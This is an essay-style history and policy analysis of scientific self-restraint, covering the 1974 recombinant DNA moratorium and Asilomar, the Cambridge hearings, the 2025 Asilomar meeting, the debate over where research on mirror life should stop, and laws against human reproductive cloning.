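The American policy of 2026 relies on scientists to report their own risky projects. Molecular biologists did something harder in 1974, when they stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments that no law forbade and did not resume them until they had agreed on safety rules. People who think a scientific field can regulate itself have cited this moratorium ever since.

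### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked on SV40, a monkey virus that can make hamster cells grow out of control. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them each time it divided. In June 1971, she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her teacher there, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and an escaped strain might spread a cancer-causing gene, so he telephoned Berg. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the worry at first, but gave up the experiment a few months later after talking to friends and colleagues.

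Mertz had doubts about genetic engineering as a whole. In 1972 she helped find a much easier way of joining DNA and used it to make the kind of molecule that worried Pollack. When she presented the work that August, someone asked whether she had put the molecules into bacteria, and she replied that she had destroyed them in a steam steriliser (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

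Berg's group lost a famous discovery because of his restraint, which did little to slow the field. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco took up the easier method and in 1973 used *E. coli* to multiply joined pieces of bacterial DNA. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, working with another of Berg's students, who had not told him. Strangers began calling Berg to ask for materials. He recalled that a caller would describe "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the danger at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

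One laboratory holding back was not enough, so in July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter to the whole field, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. They asked scientists who wanted to clone other animal DNA, as in the frog experiment, only to think carefully first. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked NIH for an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

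### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They could not agree on how dangerous the experiments were. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without rules, and he complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening, a few lawyers told the scientists they could be personally liable if someone got hurt. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg said later. The organisers wrote proposals through the night, and in the morning nearly everyone accepted them.

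Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that the participants settled for their own rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. The most famous example of scientific self-regulation was therefore partly a response to the threat of law.

Their solution was to rank experiments by estimated risk and require stronger containment for the riskier ones. This meant nobody had to put a number on the chance of an accident, which the influenza researchers later failed to do. The organisers conceded that their estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The levels below come from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

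| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Cloning most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
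| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria proven unable to spread |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Walls and airlocks fail when somebody makes a mistake, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if it gets out. Participants agreed to share such strains with anyone who wanted them. They also agreed to postpone some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product. Protection would be strictest at first, and scientists would revise it as they learned more, which made the decision corrigible in Collingridge's sense.

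NIH adopted interim rules at once and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers had to confirm that the strain was safe by feeding it to animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. NIH could not enforce the rules on companies in this way.

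### Cambridge holds its own hearing

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should build a P3 laboratory. Harvard's notice of a public meeting about the building had run in the classified section of a local newspaper and did not mention recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how some Harvard biologists objected and scientists invited a councillor to an internal review. A newspaper exposé then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

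In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended by three months. It also appointed a board of nine residents, none of whom did scientific research. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, thought the halt too narrow. Its *Current Opinion* (1976) pointed out that NIH had ranked the experiments by judgement, without measuring the risks. If the ranking was wrong, the supposedly safe experiments might be the most dangerous, because researchers did them with hardly any barriers. This is a weakness of matching containment to estimated risk, since underestimating a danger leads to too little protection against it.

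The residents listened to more than 100 hours of testimony, visited laboratories, and recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council agreed by 9 votes to 0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It required P3 work to use EK2 bacteria or better, required institutions to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, and banned any work that NIH considered more hazardous than P3. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

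Scientists had dreaded this kind of interference, but it did the industry no obvious harm. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Scheffler argues that local rules helped because investors could fund a laboratory without fearing that angry neighbours would shut it. Harvard and MIT also contributed to the cluster, so the rules may have mattered less than Scheffler suggests.

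Congress passed none of the 16 bills its members had introduced by 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill had alarmed David Baltimore, and Kennedy withdrew his support for it after scientists campaigned against it. NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

### Why the moratorium held

The National Library of Medicine says that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. The signers had no inspectors, so this can only mean that there were no known violations. Even so, the record is remarkable for a voluntary agreement among ambitious rivals, and several features of the case help explain it.

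Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" could do the experiments, which made it possible to keep the work more or less under control. Many of these scientists knew each other, and the signers included Cohen and Boyer, the two most likely to defect. A scientist who cheated would also have had trouble publishing the result and, in the United States, would probably have needed NIH funding for the next experiment.

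Scientists also gave up little by complying with the halt. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, while other recombinant DNA work continued. They knew roughly when it would end, because the signers had called for the meeting in the same letter. Those who complied lost a few months, but so did their competitors. The influenza researchers' moratorium of 2012 likewise involved a small field and began with a short fixed term, though they later extended it.

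Scientists' self-restraint weakened once they were competing for a valuable result. In January 1977, less than seven months after NIH issued its guidelines, a researcher in San Francisco who was racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's colleagues discovered the breach in early February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

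But rules could also push competitors towards safer methods. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, because animal DNA might contain hidden viruses. Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976, avoided the requirement by building an artificial gene from chemicals. Its scientists knew exactly what that gene contained, so much of the reason for the rule no longer applied.

### What does its success prove?

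The organisms that Berg and Pollack feared never appeared. Either the precautions worked or there was little to guard against, and the early safety record cannot show which. In 1978 Berg drafted a second letter, never published, noting that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm. By the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, 250 studies without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to about 1.2 percent per study, which would be far too high if an accident might start an epidemic of cancer.

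Biology provided better evidence that most of these experiments probably carried little risk from the start. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to be unlikely to settle in the human bowel. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which bacteria lack the machinery to remove, so a bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene would probably not be able to use it. After NIH relaxed its rules, scientists did vastly more of this work with far less protection, and the feared epidemic still did not occur.

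Watson concluded that the moratorium had been "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. That is unfair to the people who had to decide in 1974, because they did not know what he knew later. Learning it was worth a few months' delay. The years of hearings and strict rules that followed were a greater burden, and Berg himself called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator. Half a century later, Baltimore thought things would have been much worse if the scientists had kept quiet.

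The case shows that scientists can pause together and agree on precautions before anybody has been hurt. It is much weaker evidence that they can relinquish research permanently. The participants at Asilomar were deciding how to resume work that nearly all of them wanted to do, and the evidence soon justified doing almost all of it. The field never had to decide whether to give up an experiment that proved both valuable and deadly.

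### What Asilomar left out

In his opening remarks, Baltimore excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. He called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group had asked for a statement that an international treaty should prohibit altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out. During the final session, some participants kept trying to add that certain experiments were too dangerous ever to do. The compromise Berg offered, that some should not be done with "the type of containment available today", turned a moral objection into a problem that better equipment might solve.

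The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and Cobb says that some of its delegates at Asilomar were involved. A statement from the conference would hardly have stopped a government that was about to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Still, the organisers had asked the world to worry about accidents while setting aside deliberate harm.

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew about the application before the Asilomar meeting and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. When a former collaborator asked Cohen about it there, he refused to discuss it. Stanford later argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the attempt at self-regulation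 would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

The public was absent too, apart from the journalists and lawyers. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls research, and they did not invite him. According to one of the organisers, most participants threw away an open letter from Science for the People demanding public participation. Sinsheimer complained that same year that nobody had properly considered the wider social and ethical consequences, including the eventual engineering of human beings (Inf'OGM, 2025).

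The historian Benjamin Hurlbut traces these omissions to scientists' claim that they had the authority to define the problem for everyone. The definition mattered because biologists are the obvious people to work out how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, but they have no special standing to decide whether anyone should have this power over living things. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy is this model of self-regulation rather than its particular rules. In his view, the model secured autonomy for scientists in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

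Baltimore's opening remarks support the first part of this argument. The claim about distrust is harder to test, because so much else has affected public opinion of biotechnology since 1975. Events in Cambridge offer some evidence for it. Residents who learned of Harvard's plans from a newspaper were furious, but a board of residents with time to study the matter let the work proceed.

Defenders of the organisers reply that a four-day meeting could settle a narrow question but would have made no progress on a broad one. Baltimore made a similar argument at the final session, explaining that participants were split over whether the weapons issue was practical or philosophical. The Cambridge board also kept to a narrow question, though its members were not scientists protecting their work. They declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond their task and concentrated on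 public health.

This is a good defence of the agenda for one conference, but NIH built national rules on the results, and no comparable meeting took up the questions Baltimore had set aside. Not all of those questions were broad. The working group's proposal on weapons fit in one sentence, and in 1980 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that the treaty covered recombinant DNA.

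### Back to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at the same conference centre for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers tried to correct the faults of 1975. They invited social scientists, artists, activists, members of Indigenous groups and dozens of young researchers. They also put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement in biotechnology.

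The meeting produced no agreed statement. Over the next three months, participants wrote and revised 27 documents called "entreaties". Each needed support from only 10 percent of attendees, or about 30 people. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, one condemns biological weapons and another proposes a way to assess the risks of releasing organisms into the environment. Others cover topics ranging from mirror life to community laboratories. Two on the use of genetic engineering in conservation present the arguments on both sides and express hope for a compromise.

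Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) sharply contrasts the two meetings. The scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules. Those who signed an entreaty in 2025 were asking others to act, which gave regulators no commitment to build on. The comparison is a little harsh on the later meeting, since many participants did not do the research being discussed and had nothing to promise. But some did, and they could have made commitments about their own work.

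Those who attended disagreed about the meeting's value. Cobb, who took part, thought it had "far greater ambitions" than its predecessor and inevitably fell short, but he saw the entreaties as a beginning. He also noticed that hardly anyone discussed gain-of-function research, although the organisers had raised it, and that nobody debated editing human embryos. Joff Silberg, a biologist at Rice, told Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, that some people were frustrated by the lack of progress, but that he saw the meeting as "the first leg of a relay race". Abugu (2025), a young researcher, wrote that it had profoundly changed how she saw science and its duty to consider ethics and equity. ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology in Africa, wanted rules to take account of fifty years of experience and of what people lose when useful products are delayed.

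*The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025) is a scathing account of the meeting by Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds. She describes working groups that turned to discussing how to win public trust, without anyone asking why biotechnology had lost it. She writes that participants worried about "bad actors" elsewhere but seldom about their own work. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". Kosmehl campaigns against the industry and went expecting self-criticism, so her account is not neutral, but it is a useful warning that inviting a wider range of people does not by itself make scientists more willing to restrain themselves.

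Imperiale doubts that anyone could repeat the success of 1975, because the tools are now cheap and widely available. Rice University gives an example from the meeting. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left the known viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the new version online.

Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because once large investors are involved it is usually too late to do much. By that standard, the scientists of 1975 met only just in time, because Stanford had already applied for its patent and Boyer founded Genentech fourteen months later.

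## At what point on the path should research stop?

In 1974 molecular biologists paused experiments that they hoped to resume within months. Fifty years later, scientists asked their colleagues never to create mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody had made or knew how to make, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Most experts who have studied the question agree that nobody should create it, but they disagree about how much of the research leading towards it should also stop.

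### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to fit exactly over the other. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. Living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*.

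Molecules in the body act on each other partly by fitting together, and a mirror molecule often fits badly, like a left hand in a right-hand glove. That can make it a good medicine, because the enzymes that break down ordinary proteins have trouble with mirror ones. A mirror drug can therefore last longer in the body and is less likely to provoke an immune response. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the record of a British expert meeting, lists other possible uses, such as new treatments for infections, optical materials and durable DNA for storing data. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, warn that nobody knows the long-term effects of such stable molecules. But the molecules can't copy themselves, so a company that found a problem could stop making them.

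The mismatch that makes a mirror drug useful would be dangerous in a mirror bacterium, which could copy itself. The body first detects bacteria with receptors that bind to particular molecules, and *Microbial Primer*, a review of the subject, explains that virtually all of those molecules are handed. The reversed versions probably wouldn't trigger the receptors. The part of the immune system that makes antibodies is more flexible, but Imperiale and Casadevall think it would lack important help because immune cells probably couldn't cut mirror proteins into the fragments they need.

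Outside the body, viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria, and other microbes eat them. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak said he was certain mirror bacteria would resist normal phages. If the microbes that eat bacteria couldn't digest them either, mirror bacteria might spread through soil, water, crops and animals with little to limit their numbers.

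### How the people pursuing it changed their minds

This isolation from other life first looked like a safety feature. In their book *Regenesis*, the Harvard geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested that mirror organisms could support a separate industrial biology, safe from infection and unable to affect anything else. In *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026) say early enthusiasts missed how risky it would be to create something that replicates and does not decay. Some scientists had noticed sooner, and BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* dates the first warnings to 1992.

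In February 2019 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, gathered some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists for four days to think of exciting, high-risk projects. They identified mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). That year the foundation awarded $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (quoted in Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity, and someone there suggested that he look into mirror life (Ornes, 2026).

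A University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells described the change of mind in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The work had been a thrilling puzzle. Each researcher had concentrated on one part of it, and none was equipped to judge what a finished organism might do to ecosystems or patients. The biologist joined the early discussions of the danger only because of separate work on biosafety, and began to argue against mirror life when the group could not think of a reliable way to make it safe.

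In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The 38 authors included Szostak, Church, Esvelt and several people who had once wanted to build mirror cells. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the fears about them were mistaken, and asked funders not to support such work.

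Others soon agreed. According to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. That year, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life, and participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting discussed the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium. In its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board proposed a global forum to agree on red lines "well before mirror life becomes feasible".

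There seems to be time for that. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which the research organisation RAND published in November, estimates that scientists might create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Participants at the British meeting had thought it at least decades away. These are guesses, and biologists have not yet built even an ordinary living cell from scratch. Cuéllar and colleagues think that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might succeed sooner.

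Imperiale and Casadevall find it reassuring that the debate began before anyone had done a dangerous experiment, whereas the influenza dispute began after the viruses already existed. The Minnesota biologist was less comfortable and wrote that the field had been lucky. Ethicists attended the 2019 workshop, but it still recommended work on mirror bacteria. The project lacked people who knew immunology and ecology, and no procedure required anyone to consult them.

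### Doubts about the danger

Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion was not strong, because short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, since they do not depend on handedness, and thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He sees a much greater threat in drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally or that jump to people from animals.

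Some evidence supports Perrin on immunity. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a mirror amino acid, and Imperiale and Casadevall cite a vaccine based on that coat which made mice produce antibodies. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but say they would not want to rely on this kind of response for survival. The British experts added that a mirror bacterium might be less able to invade cells or cause disease, for the same reason that the body would be less able to detect it. They could not say which effect would be stronger.

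But these arguments are mostly about infected patients, whom doctors can treat with antibiotics. The Government Office for Science noted that nobody can treat a forest or an ocean that way. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that neither he nor his co-authors had thought of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

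Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made an objection that does apply to ecosystems. He told the same magazine that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Most of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. That is a good reason to expect slow growth, but some ordinary bacteria live on simple substances that have no handedness, and their mirror versions presumably could too. Even a slow-growing mirror bacterium might spread if nothing ate it.

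Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, is doubtful for another reason. He told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that nobody is close to building such an organism or knows whether one would be viable outside very controlled conditions. He is right, which means the warning is uncertain too.

Nobody can safely settle how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, because the decisive experiment would be to make one. This is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, since people might learn the answer just as they lost control. Safer experiments can answer part of the question. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, offers grants to scientists who test how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules or which antibiotics would work, without making anything close to a bacterium.

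Imperiale and Casadevall suggest another safe line of inquiry, which is to look for mirror organisms in nature. Scientists have never managed to grow most of the world's microbes, and a few of those might conceivably be mirror organisms, though there is no evidence of any. If some are, other living things can probably cope with them.

The case for precaution is stronger for mirror bacteria than it was for influenza. Refusing to make a transmissible influenza virus might leave the world less ready for a natural one, but nobody knows of a natural mirror plague to prepare for. Perrin and Ellington in effect dispute only one of Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning, that the feared outcome is realistic. They would have to be very confident that it is unrealistic to justify going ahead.

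### Candidate lines

If nobody should make a mirror bacterium, scientists still need to know which earlier steps they may take. The 2024 article said little about this. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), a group of five that included two of its signatories, complained that people could read it as allowing everything until making a mirror bacterium had become almost trivial. People could also read it as forbidding any work that could someday help make one, including a great deal of biochemistry.

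Some argue that a good line marks a difference that anyone can recognise and that people care about. They think the rule against genetic changes that descendants would inherit has lasted about 50 years because it is easy to grasp. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases is much weaker, since people disagree about whether deafness is a serious disease.

They listed five possible lines for mirror research without choosing between them, and other experts have suggested a limit on mirror DNA. Several proposals concern the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins. The main options run from the latest point on the path to the earliest:

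| Where research would stop | What it would leave free | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror cell | Everything short of a cell | Little would stand between legal research and disaster |
| A large mirror genome | Short pieces of mirror DNA, including possible drugs | Somebody has to choose a length, and DNA data storage might suffer |
| A mirror ribosome | Most other mirror molecules | Medicine might lose a better way to make mirror proteins |
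| Any ribosome made from scratch, even an ordinary one | Existing biochemistry | It would stop useful work unrelated to mirror life |

Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues that research should stop well before anyone makes a mirror cell. He told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not "draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because someone who crossed it even slightly would already have put the world at risk. His company gives him a reason to defend research on mirror molecules, which makes his call for a wide margin more persuasive. He also warned that scientists are already eroding some possible lines before anyone has discussed whether to keep them.

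There are practical reasons to agree with him. Evans and colleagues point out that by the time someone had assembled most of a mirror cell, scientists and companies might have invested too much to stop. Allowing only cells with built-in safeguards would not help much. Weakened bacteria worked well after Asilomar because the ordinary bacteria were not very dangerous. The British experts considered "safety switches" for synthetic cells and thought that evolution or a hostile person might get round them.

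The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. Evans and colleagues suggest that making one could be prohibited for now, because a scientist would know immediately on doing so and no mirror cell could live without one. But a mirror ribosome could make proteins for medicines, and participants at the British meeting heard that chemists cannot yet produce some promising mirror molecules in quantity. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one. He could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell, but that condition moves the limit to a later step and relies on everyone to comply.

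A mirror ribosome is a step towards a mirror organism, but it could also replace one. According to the British record, a key motive for wanting the organism is to produce mirror molecules on a large scale. That motive would mostly disappear if scientists could make the molecules in quantity without a living cell. Forbidding the ribosome might then preserve a reason to build the organism, which would be worse. This is the best argument for useful intermediate work, but it depends on the ribosome being much better than improved chemistry at making the molecules, and nobody has shown that it would be.

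A limit on mirror genomes looks easier to justify. Many of the useful molecules are short, whereas an organism needs much more DNA. Companies that make DNA to order could check the length of each order, so the rule would pass Joy's test for verification. Lean and colleagues report that the 2024 warning called for regulation to prevent the production of mirror genomes. The rule would be less effective against a laboratory that made its own DNA, which is a reason to combine it with a pause at the ribosome.

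### Stopping to think, or stopping altogether

Evans and colleagues want scientists and the public to stop and reassess at each line. If the benefits of the next step turn out to be large and the risks small, research could continue to the next line. They call this "look before you leap", and they worry that a fixed prohibition would become a ban on useful science.

A RAND physical scientist replied in Issues in Science and Technology that this procedure would bind only people who follow rules. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long, expensive basic research alone, but could complete it if reputable laboratories had already published most of it. The scientist therefore wants a "firebreak", a gap too wide for such a person to cross, even if medicine loses something.

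Joy admired the same reasoning in the American decision to abandon biological weapons. It suits mirror life well because the organism would be very hard to invent but perhaps not to copy. That difference in difficulty will shrink as tools improve. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to reduce the cost and complexity of making mirror life, so a line that leaves a safe margin today may leave too little in ten years. Those who reassess the line should be able to move it earlier as well as later.

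Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, another RAND study, doubt that governments can adapt as they go. They expect few reliable warning signs and think containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. This is a strong objection to reassessing only after the first organism exists, but a weaker one to pausing at the ribosome, because the ribosome would itself be a fairly clear sign that the organism was getting closer.

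Lean and colleagues would watch for danger over a whole research programme. They describe five stages between the modified RNA in today's vaccines, which they consider low in risk, and a full mirror organism. At each stage, reviewers would ask how long the material lasts, how well it escapes detection and whether it can replicate by itself. This might catch combinations of harmless-looking projects that a single red line would miss. But scientists and funders also need a rule simple enough to apply to one proposal, and a scale of gradually increasing risk does not give them one. In *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), published by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, GESDA's Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines. A narrow rule can still apply early on the path.

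There is no general agreement yet on where research should stop. The American funding prohibition that ASPR published in July 2026 names the creation of mirror organisms but no earlier step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that is still preparing advice on where guardrails could go. The group's four leaders include the heads of the European Research Council and a Chinese research institute.

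Fady suggests starting with a worldwide moratorium on research explicitly aimed at bringing mirror cells closer. Almost everyone could accept this, mainly because it would stop very few researchers. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of none pursuing that goal. The moratorium would not cover scientists who want a mirror ribosome for some other purpose. It would still be useful because it would make funders and universities state their position before they have money or careers at stake.

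### When the danger can be separated from the benefit

Oehm thinks this debate is easier than most because mirror molecules offer most of the benefits and little of the danger, while the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall reached a similar result with three questions they had devised for gain-of-function research. They asked whether the work addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether scientists can minimise the danger. Most mirror molecules largely passed. Mirror organisms failed the first question, because there may be safer ways to make the same molecules, and the third, because even a tiny chance of escape matters if the result could be extinction.

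Restraint is easy when people can have the benefit without making the dangerous product. Nanotechnology became less frightening once Drexler decided that a molecular factory did not need to copy itself. The H5N1 experiments were harder to give up because their supporters wanted to learn from the transmissible virus itself, so a regulator could not remove the danger and keep the experiment. A good first test is therefore to ask what a researcher wants from a risky project, which people can do without knowing the probability of disaster.

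The test has limits. Responsible scientists have little reason to continue when they would lose little by stopping, but that does not deter someone who wants the dangerous result. Kalra and colleagues list people who might believe mirror life could serve as a controllable weapon, along with those who reject the warnings. The early steps are also harder to separate from useful research than the final one, since the same ribosome could be used to make drugs or to build a mirror cell.

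Restraint can also become harder to maintain. Cuéllar and colleagues stress that chemists can already make mirror molecules without any organism, but the British experts found that this does not yet work at scale for some of the most promising ones. If those molecules became important medicines and stayed expensive, making them in mirror organisms would look attractive again. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass said he could imagine a future drug company promising to keep its mirror life safely contained. Funders could make such an offer less tempting by paying now for better chemical methods, which some scientists have proposed as the alternative to mirror cells.

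## Do laws against cloning and heritable editing hold?

Mirror life is relatively easy to give up because mirror molecules offer most of its benefits. People who want a cloned child, or a child with edited genes, have no such substitute. Many governments have prohibited using a cloned or edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though some of them still allow laboratory work on embryos. As far as anyone knows, nobody has broken the rule against reproductive cloning, but a Chinese scientist broke the rule against heritable genome editing in 2018. Heritable editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Several companies now hope to do this legally.

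### Why is there no human clone?

Dolly the sheep was born near Edinburgh in July 1996, and the news came out the following February. Scientists had removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from a ewe that had died years before, and given it an electric shock to make it divide. The method failed about 250 times before it worked, according to *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020). Governments hurried to ban human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001 with a sentence of up to ten years, and France later set a maximum of thirty.

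These laws left large gaps. The US Congress never passed a ban, and Scientific American noted that some states had none either. In March 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity, but did not specify which kinds were. Britain, which licensed research cloning, voted against it.

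In the first years after Dolly, several people said they would clone a human. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed to have started pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration stopped them. They moved to the Bahamas, said in December 2002 that a cloned baby called Eve had been born, and by 2004 claimed to have produced 14 clones. They allowed no independent tests of the children, and few people believed them.

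Human cloning later became much more feasible. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys. Yet by 2020 Greely, a law professor at Stanford, knew of nobody who had since tried to make a cloned baby or even announced a plan to, which he called "a real mystery".

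Law can't fully explain it because, as Greely points out, the laws had hardly changed since people were announcing clones, and many countries had never passed any. The FDA did stop the Raëlians in West Virginia, but it had no authority over them in the Bahamas.

The difficulty of cloning probably explains more. The Chinese group needed about 80 embryos and six pregnancies to get two live monkeys, and those were clones of a fetus. When the group used cells from adult monkeys, which is closer to what most customers would want, 22 pregnancies produced two infants that soon died. Someone cloning a person would need many eggs and many women willing to go through pregnancies that would mostly fail, which is hard to arrange in secret. Reputable doctors would also have to answer for the failures. The Tech Interactive, a science museum in California, says that surviving clones often have health problems,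 though a 2016 study of 13 cloned sheep, four of them from Dolly's cell line, found them mostly healthy in old age.

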